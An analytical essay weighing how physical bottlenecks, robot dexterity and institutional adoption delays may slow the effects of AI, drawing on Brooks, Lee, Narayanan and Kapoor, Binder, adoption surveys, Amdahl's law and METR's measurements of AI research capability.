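People who think the physical world slows every route to transformative AI mostly accept that AI may think very well without a body. They still expect its results to arrive slowly, because someone has to test them, build them and persuade other people to use them. Even an AI with flawless reasoning and memory would have to wait for these steps. Cells take days to grow in a dish, a chip factory takes years to build, and hospital staff can take just as long to trust a new tool.

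This view combines two kinds of delay. A physical bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of a whole process because somebody or something has to move, build or observe matter. An adoption delay is the time people and institutions take to accept a technology, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. Roboticists have special knowledge of physical bottlenecks, particularly in making machines, but they learn much less from their work about how quickly a law firm will change its habits. Brooks is a partial exception because his companies have sold robots on a large scale, although his customers were buying machines rather than purely cognitive AI.

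### Brooks's four time scales

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | His examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model in 1943 to success at labelling images in 2012 and language models a decade later |
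| Hype | No set figure, but it can appear within a year | AI agents, absent from advertisements on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025 and on most of them a year later |
| Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | The Unix operating system; self-driving cars |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, commercial air travel, container shipping |

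The claim about software matters most for purely cognitive AI. Brooks accepts that another copy of a program costs nothing to make and needs little supply chain if the computers already exist. He thinks software spreads slowly because some businesses wait to see how it works for others and some don't want to change their practices. Bell Labs, for example, began developing Unix in 1969, and commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows dominated the market. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the computers behind online services and billions of mobile devices.

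Unix is a weak example because one product can take much longer to win a market than its *type* of software takes to spread. In 2000, most people who were not using Unix were using Windows, which did much the same job.

The history of self-driving cars has a different problem, because most of the 39 years it covers went on research and engineering rather than deployment. Brooks starts it in 1987, when he heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis in 2012, and he notes that Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. But by his own definition deployment begins with a solidly engineered product, and the Munich car was a research vehicle. Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* also includes a research contribution from his own career that took thirty years to start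 becoming practical, and this example has the same problem.

His claim about the whole economy has better historical support. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity in the 19th century later and less than people had believed, and an IMF article (December 2025) uses his work to explain why. The gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. The sectors that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much. Firms also had to reorganise by moving workers into factories.

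Of those reasons, only the need for firms to reorganise clearly applies to AI. Desk work is already a large part of rich economies, so a technology that is useful for desk work does not need its sector to grow first.

Language models have already been through the research stage. If deployment began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Brooks's figures imply mass adoption in about 2042 at the earliest and a reshaped economy after 2072. When a reader suggested that such cycles were shortening, perhaps to ten years from twenty to fifty, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. His warning is fair, but he picked the examples himself and does not say how many technologies spread faster.

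### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, bases his expectations on machines he has watched in the street. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he recalls visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are not everywhere.

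Lee admits he can't say exactly why, but he guesses that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that deliveries earned too little profit to pay for fast growth. He does not think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

Waymo also took longer than the early results suggested. Lee says its software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement meant reducing the number of errors by a factor of 100.

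Since then the company has also needed cars and permission. In April 2025, *Hardware is hard* (Lee, 2025) described a trip to Los Angeles, where Waymo was not yet allowed to operate at the airport. Lee took a shuttle to the economy car park, walked to its edge and hailed a driverless taxi. The car could presumably have driven the last stretch, so the delay was entirely in adoption, and better sensors would not have shortened it.

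Waymo now serves 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Brooks wrote that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, but that is roughly the size of its whole fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of just over 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco area, which strengthens Brooks's point about small scale.

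The fleet may not stay small for long. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company intends to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months. Two more expansions at that pace would give it half a million cars by the spring of 2030. Companies often miss such targets, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. But a technology can take decades to become reliable and then spread quickly, so the time since its first demonstration is a poor guide to how fast it will spread once it works.

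Lee expects it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. His main worry is durability. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, the robot has to go back to the factory, and no business can afford to use it. Roboticists are the right people to ask about durability, but they have less to contribute on questions such as airport permits.

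### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest account of adoption delays, in an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and a newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. According to a guide in the newsletter, they do not expect AI's abilities to stop improving. They think its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, because benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it.

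Slides for a talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

- Researchers develop new methods, but tend to crowd around the same popular ideas.
- Companies turn the methods into products, which have to be reliable as well as capable. An AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.
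- Individuals start using the products, which takes time to learn and is risky where errors are costly.
- Organisations, laws and norms adapt, as factories had to when they switched to electricity.

These limits have little to do with robot dexterity. If a perfect humanoid robot went on sale tomorrow, hospitals would still need to test it, and insurers would still need to decide who pays if it drops a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would therefore be about as strong even if roboticists were optimistic. Their example of a slow-adapting institution is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise.

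Self-driving cars are the exception, because their delays were both physical and social. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improved by practice, since better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But safety concerns limited how much more driving developers could allow at each step, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from real situations in which mistakes have serious consequences.

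*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If people need so little experience, the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and future AI may learn faster. This is a good answer to the claim that the physical world itself limits the speed of progress, but it does not show when AI will learn as efficiently as people do.

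The AI Futures Project's main reply is that the most aggressive adopters of AI will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, where decision tools often rely on statistical methods that are decades old, but the AI Futures Project thinks these are the most cautious users. It is most concerned with AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work, know how to use the latest models and have a strong motive to do so. If AI can speed up AI research, these companies don't have to wait for the average firm to learn how to use it.

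Cautious institutions also contain people who are less cautious. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in sampling and question wording probably explain much of the gap, so neither figure is strong evidence.

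How much fast adopters matter depends on the forecast. A few laboratories could be enough to start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at a growing rate, and one army could be enough to use weapons dangerously. But fast adopters could not transform retail, schooling or medicine by themselves, because millions of other people would have to change what they do. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they require building robots and refitting factories. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

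### How much a slow step holds back the rest

Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent thinking and four spent building things and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the six months shrink to about two days. The four months of physical work remain, so the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster.

This is an application of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then:

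speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 100, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or 2.46. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 2.5. Once thinking is this fast, the speed-up depends almost entirely on how much of the original time was physical. The same AI would make a project 9 times faster if thinking took 90% of the time, and 50 times faster if it took 99%.

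Lee's account of automation fits this formula well. He expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. If the person's share takes 1% of the job's original time and does not get faster, the whole job can become at most 100 times faster.

One reply is that Amdahl's law assumes that the steps are fixed, but a team with almost unlimited capacity for thinking would redesign the project around its bottleneck. It could simulate more, choose its experiments more carefully and run several at once. If that halved the four months of physical work, the project's overall speedup would rise from 2.5 times to 4.9 times.

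Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. One common version, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, uses a single number for how easily one input can replace another. This number, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which the ratio of thinking to physical work rises when thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work. With equal weights on thinking (*T*) and physical work (*P*), output is:

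*Y* = (0.5 × *T*^*r* + 0.5 × *P*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

In this example, both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Thinking then rises to 100 while physical work stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output is 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30. The formula divides by zero at an elasticity of exactly 1, but as the elasticity approaches 1, output approaches the square root of *T* × *P*, which is 10.

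| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no replacement possible) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function with an elasticity of 0.5 and shares of time as weights. Anyone who argues from it that AI will have modest effects is therefore assuming that thinking is a fairly poor substitute for physical work.

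Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what thinking alone can achieve, but the ceiling can be high. In the row for 0.9, it is 512 times the original output, which would be far more than an industrial revolution.

Much of the disagreement between Brooks and people who expect rapid transformation is about this elasticity, although they rarely put it that way. Brooks and Lee describe thinking as a poor substitute for factories, repairs and customer support, while the AI Futures Project describes a world in which enough intelligence can overcome most obstacles. One measurement can't settle the matter, because the elasticity may differ between AI research and the economy as a whole. It also probably rises with time, since a laboratory that can't replace its equipment this month can reorganize over ten years to make use of cheap thinking.

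As an example of such a redesign, Lee thinks that cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could still do most tasks, even if somebody had to refit the world's machines with bigger knobs. The calculation also holds physical work constant, but a very capable AI might help people build machines faster. Both points make slow progress on robot hands less of an obstacle than it first appears, though refitting the world's machines would itself be a huge physical job.

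### Has AI spread faster than other software?

Language models are a direct test of Brooks's claim that software takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 45% were using generative AI by late 2024. It had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, although at work it had only matched the personal computer. By May 2026 the share had reached 62%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). If mass adoption means that most people have started using a technology, generative AI reached it in less than four years.

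Narayanan and Kapoor reject this measure. A personal computer was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, so they would rather measure how much people use AI and what for. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Measures of depth do support them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of US work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% by mid-2026, and that workers thought AI was saving them 2.2% of all hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected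 employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half in about 2061, even later than Brooks's rule would suggest. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in late 2034. Less than two years of data is too little to show which extrapolation is better, and some manual work may never involve AI.

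Averages also hide how unevenly firms adopt AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms were using AI around the start of 2026, but 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services were. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI has continued to rise quickly, from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, according to Census Bureau data that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's argument about fast adopters, although using AI is a much smaller change than reorganising around it.

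Brooks's figure of 20 years is therefore wrong about how fast software can reach people, but it could still be right about how long businesses take to rebuild their work around it. Data on which workers use AI help separate adoption delays from physical ones. In the St. Louis Fed data, only 5% of animal caretakers and 10% of licensed practical and vocational nurses use it at work, and nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect biological specimens from patients. Robots might eventually change that. But only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, when a common measure of how well it suits their work predicts 61%. The likely reasons are privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes, and better robots would not remove either.

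## The view that capable AI would solve robotics

Some forecasters argue that capable AI would make robots much better within a few years. If they are right, Brooks's prediction that robot hands will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 is partly a prediction that AI will not become very capable before then. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all remote work by 2030 should accept his dates only if his reasons would still hold if that AI controlled the robots.

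AI could improve robots by controlling them moment by moment, as a remote human operator would. It could also design better hands, sensors and training methods. Direct control could begin almost at once, but it only helps if existing hardware is good enough. Better designs could fix inadequate hardware, but this would take longer because someone has to build and test each one.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

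In her debate with Lee, Cotra asks whether humanoid robots are of so little use because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards brains, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make thousands of existing robots useful. Lee puts more weight on bodies. Besides his worry about durability, he points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

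Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving with a doctorate in physics, argues in detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a lack of intelligence has held robots back. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great cost. Machines do skilled work when people control them remotely. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and others have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. Binder concludes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because remote jobs collectively already require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.

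Binder's argument implies that good robots will follow soon after AI masters every kind of remote work, including the parts that most resemble driving a crane. Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect AI to master those parts last. An AI could excel at mathematics, programming and law while still misjudging how a heavy object will swing, and it might transform desk work without being able to pilot anything. The argument therefore does not imply that good robots would soon follow an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Binder himself thinks current AI is not close to AGI in his sense.

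The large models that supply good judgement are also too slow for fine control of motion and force, which needs many adjustments a second. Developers now pair a large model with a small, fast one that produces the movements.

### How much industrial work needs hands

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Binder has written a series of essays on the idea and discusses it in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). In July 2026 he asked whether anyone would know what machines to build in place of human workers. To answer this, he estimated how much of their work requires a body.

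He started from US government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. He replaced the workers with chips and robots, and calculated which industries an economy would need if its only purpose were to reproduce itself. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result, while waiters, doctors, teachers and most consumer goods disappear. He then broke the remaining occupations into activities using O\*NET, a US database that describes what each job involves. He weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted them by what a machine would need to do them.

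| Kind of work | Share of the total | How he expects machines to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | Over half | AI handles the records, paperwork and coordination |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading instruments and inspecting parts | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones where the sensor has to move |
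| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
| Manual work in the field, mostly outdoors | About 10.5% | Construction machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly humanoid robots, and equipment with easily replaced modules |

Manual work makes up 33% of the total. Half of it takes place in factories, 32% in the field and 18% in installation and repair.

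He considers factories the easiest because their owners can control the surroundings and the flow of parts. Field work is less predictable, but much of it is coarse and heavy, and excavators and cranes already supply the force. Repair is the hardest because breakdowns vary and the faulty part may be in a cramped space designed for human arms. Capable AI could diagnose the fault, so the remaining difficulty is getting a machine to reach the part and fix it.

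He concedes that current machines could not do some tasks. No machine can route a wiring harness, the bundle of cables inside a car or an appliance, from start to finish, because the cables have no fixed shape. Machines also have trouble with work done by feel, such as tightening a fastener inside a cabinet where no camera can see it. A free-standing robot may also be unable to push hard without bracing itself against something. He guesses that a few per cent of tasks would be impossible to automate today and a larger share would be awkward.

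These percentages rest heavily on his own judgement. He chose the categories and sorted the activities into them, and someone else might have sorted many differently. Inspecting a pump counts as perception, for instance, but somebody may have to unbolt the cover first. The step from a category to the conclusion that machines could do the work is weaker still. For construction, he says a rigorous study would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he has not done this. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

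The breakdown also describes a hypothetical economy that leaves out nursing, cooking and cleaning, because a self-reproducing industry would not need them. Even if every figure is right, the breakdown has little bearing on when robots will help elderly people out of bed. It is much more relevant to forecasts about industrial growth than to forecasts that machines will do most human labour.

### Brooks on touch

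Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* makes the most detailed case that robots are held back by their bodies, and it is mainly about touch. It describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is more than most robots can do.

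A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Different types respond to pressure, vibration or stretching. A robot hand from the Chinese firm Unitree has 94 touch sensors, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The simulated hands in a recent dexterity test, described in Le Fil Robotique's *Evo-DexBench* (2026), have 123, less than 1% of the human number. Robot hands are also often weak. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, but the Shadow hand, which its makers call the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can carry only 4 kg.

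Brooks does not think more training will make up for the missing sensors, because developers are collecting the wrong data. Robot makers such as Figure and Tesla want their robots to learn from videos of people using their hands. They are encouraged by the success of machine learning on speech, images and language. But in each of those fields, Brooks argues, engineers first put the data into a form that suited human perception. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch, and a video of a hand does not show how hard the fingers are pressing.

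Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Developers usually train a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into an immediate action. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then slide a finger under it", and use touch to adjust it as they go. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident both criticisms would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of his argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

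The main reply is that people can do skilled work with much less than a healthy hand. Binder gives the example of amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. If a human mind can do so much with a hook, a capable AI might do as much with a simple gripper. The example is good evidence that skilled work does not always need fingertips. But these amputees still have the rest of a human body, including the shoulder muscles that pull the cable and let them feel its resistance. A robot that relied on cameras alone would have less information.

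Another reply is that the workplace could change. Factories need dexterous workers partly because people designed every process around human hands. Designers could instead use connectors that a machine can join and parts that slide into position on pins. Existing machines can also sometimes do without skin, as when an automatic screwdriver detects a crossed thread from how the resistance to turning changes. Clara Collier, the editor who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions a similar argument about self-driving cars, whose cameras are worse than human eyes but whose lidar and radar partly compensate.

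Brooks agrees with more of this than his reputation suggests. He mainly disputes the claim that humanoids will take over human jobs without any change to how the work is done, which would require near-human dexterity. In his January 2026 scorecard, he writes that the new dexterity "may turn out to be special purpose". He praises suction grippers, which work better because packaging companies have chosen plastics that the cups can grip, and thinks that purely visual training may be enough for them. Brooks and Binder could therefore both be right, Brooks about robot hands and Binder about new factories. They would still disagree about how much of the economy can do without human-like hands, and how soon. That depends partly on existing buildings, pipes and machines, many of which will need repairs for decades and were not designed for robots.

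### Why so few people operate robots for a living

If robots lack only intelligence, having a person control them remotely should solve the problem. In a discussion of the sceptical essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, one participant noted that many people around the world would gladly control robots for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any employers hire them. The participant took this as evidence that existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs even with human-level AI controlling them.

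A rough calculation gives the argument some support. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, about the price of 1X's household humanoid, and works half as fast as a local employee who earns $20 an hour. At $1 an hour, two hours of remote control would cost $2 and replace an hour of local work, saving $18. The robot would pay for itself after about 2,200 hours of use, or a little over a year of full-time work. If employers don't use remote-controlled robots even at these prices, the robots are probably much slower than assumed here, break down too often or cannot do the job at all.

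There are other explanations, though. Binder argues that remote control has been worth the trouble only where a person could not be present, as with radioactive material. The equipment also limits the operator. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, explains that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. An AI connected directly to the robot's motors and sensors would avoid some of these problems. The robot's body can therefore do at least as much as a remote operator can make it do, and may be able to do more.

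Cheap humanoids are also very new, so employers have had little time to try them. According to Brooks, every humanoid maker that planned to put robots in customers' homes at the start of 2026 intended to have a person control them remotely. In one demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal*, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used 1X's robot to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The robot was slow, but its hardware was capable of all three tasks.

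Recordings of remotely operated robots mostly show light work in homes and on tabletops. They contain few examples of robots using tools or applying much force, perhaps because the robots' hands cannot do it or because researchers have not tried such tasks. The recordings therefore support Binder's claims about packing and sorting better than his claims about building sites and repairs.

A reader of Inference Magazine gave the simplest version of the argument that capable AI would solve robotics. People learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI that had been through an intelligence explosion should manage at least as well, and all robotics would become no harder than remote-controlled robotics. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not establish how hard remote-controlled robotics is, which also depends on the hardware. For example, even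 a perfect operator cannot lift 20 kg with a robot hand that can carry only 4 kg.

### What robots learned in 2026

The strongest recent evidence that capable AI would solve robotics comes from the start-up Physical Intelligence. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, controls many kinds of robot and can make espresso, fold boxes and peel vegetables without separate training for each task. The model receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, but no touch data (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

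In one experiment, Physical Intelligence had its model fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data included laundry folding by a much smaller robot but none by these arms, which need a different technique. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model succeeded as often as expert human operators did when they first tried the task with the same arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience and would presumably have improved with practice on these arms.

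The model did less well with an air fryer. When told only to load a sweet potato into it, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after several rounds of coaching, Physical Intelligence could train the model to generate the instructions itself. The company searched the training data for similar examples and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some data from another type of arm. This suggests the model can combine learned skills in new ways, although it still needs help to do so reliably.

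Brooks could fairly answer that T-shirts are an easy case. Holson had already explained that folding them takes little force, the camera can see the grip, and an accuracy of one to three centimetres is enough. Lighting a match meets none of these conditions. But Holson had also proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of harder chores, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, which Brooks cited in September 2025 as evidence of how far robots had to go. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which nobody had completed by July 2026. Robots are progressing faster than one would expect from Brooks's essay, although a robot that completes a task on video is still far from being a product.

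Simulated tests from the autumn of 2026 gave mixed results. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned from 50,000 hours of video of people using their hands, followed by some training on robots. It succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes but only 69% of the time when the scenes varied at random. The best model on the main leaderboard of another test, RoboDojo, succeeded only 36% of the time, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Entries from Nvidia and OpenAI scored lower. The tests differ in difficulty, so their scores are not comparable, but neither suggests that robots can yet handle any situation they meet. Because the robots were simulated, worn motors or weak hands cannot explain the low scores, which are therefore some evidence that the AI controlling the robots is inadequate.

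Developers have also begun to collect the data that Brooks says is missing. In November 2026 Robbyant, a subsidiary of China's Ant Group, released LingBot-Touch, a model of touch for robot hands. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports that the model learned from nearly 5,000 hours of real touch recordings from three types of sensor. That weakens Brooks's claim that nobody can store touch in a useful form, but robot hands still have too few sensors. Other developers still rely on video. Runway's Praxis-1 learns mostly from footage that shows the action from the outside (Le Fil Robotique, *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique*, 2026).

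### Why testing may stay slow

AI could speed up all of this research, but probably by less than it speeds up research on AI itself. Inference Magazine points out that a better AI researcher can be tested inside a data centre, whereas a better robot has to be tested in the real world. These tests are expensive, and a robot's mistakes can break things. Google once ran a room full of robot arms that practised around the clock, but closed it. Realistic simulations would help, and AI could help to write them, but they are hardest to make for soft materials, friction and fine finger movements, where robots most need the practice.

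Running tests side by side would save time on some problems. Most hand movements last only a second or two, so if each attempt took ten seconds, including resetting the objects, 1,000 robot arms could make more than eight million attempts a day. But finding out whether an artificial skin survives a month of heavy use takes about a month, however many samples a laboratory tests at once. Engineers can sometimes speed up the wear, although they then have to check that the faster test predicts wear in ordinary use.

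Developing new hardware therefore involves delays that more thinking can't remove. The British research agency ARIA is funding new touch sensors, artificial muscles and ways for robots to use fewer gearboxes. AI could propose better materials and rule out bad designs, which should reduce the number of prototypes needed, but someone would still have to build them. Capable AI might operate existing robots within months of its arrival but still need years to give them hands that can work by feel.

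### How to tell who is right

The most informative experiment would be to give current robots the best available human operators. The operators would need months of practice, good equipment and a list of real jobs from factories, building sites and repair shops, rather than chores chosen for demonstration videos. If they could do most of the jobs at a reasonable speed, bad software would be the main obstacle, and forecasts for robots should move much earlier whenever forecasts for AI do. If they kept failing at the same jobs after months of practice, the cause would probably be the robots' bodies or the operators' controls. Giving half of the operators touch and force feedback would help show which, and would directly test Brooks's main claim.

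Cotra suggests asking whether anybody could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which mass production can usually reduce. If nobody could build one at any price, robotics needs new inventions, and Brooks's dates look more reasonable. Cotra and Lee would both watch how humanoids' capabilities change over the next two or three years, and Lee would look particularly at what they cost and how easily their owners can repair them.

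Companies without a stake in the answer may soon supply some evidence on whether hardware or software limits robots. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots. If the same software works well on expensive arms but badly on cheap ones, the hardware is at fault. Failure on both, at jobs a practised remote operator can do with either, would mean the software is at fault.

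## Whether AI research can speed up without robots

AI research is the clearest case of work that purely cognitive AI might transform, because developers can build and test a better model without physical work outside a data centre. If AI did most of the research, each generation of models could help build the next, and AI might become far more capable before any robot could reliably place a parcel inside a front door.

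### The research loop

Improving an AI model involves a repeating series of steps:

1. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter the training data.
2. The researcher or an AI agent writes the code to try it.
3. They test the idea in small training runs.
4. If it works, developers use it in the full training run of a new model, which can take three months or more.
5. They measure what the new model can do and look for further ideas. The new model can also help with every step of the next cycle.

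None of this requires physical work, but training and testing need chips, electricity and data centres, which people have to make, build and repair. Most of the chips' time goes on trying out ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that never directly produced a public model.

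Developers can use better software in their research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on a feedback loop that improves only software, while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. The loop's speed depends on how much of the researchers' work AI can do and how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

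### What AI can already do

The evaluator METR gives AI models software and research tasks and compares their performance with skilled people's. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take an expert. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds on a task that would take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

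The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

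The exact numbers are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. In March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Models are also weaker at work that takes judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training AI by trial and error is easiest when a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Much of AI research is programming, but it also involves choosing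 research directions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the in-house research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

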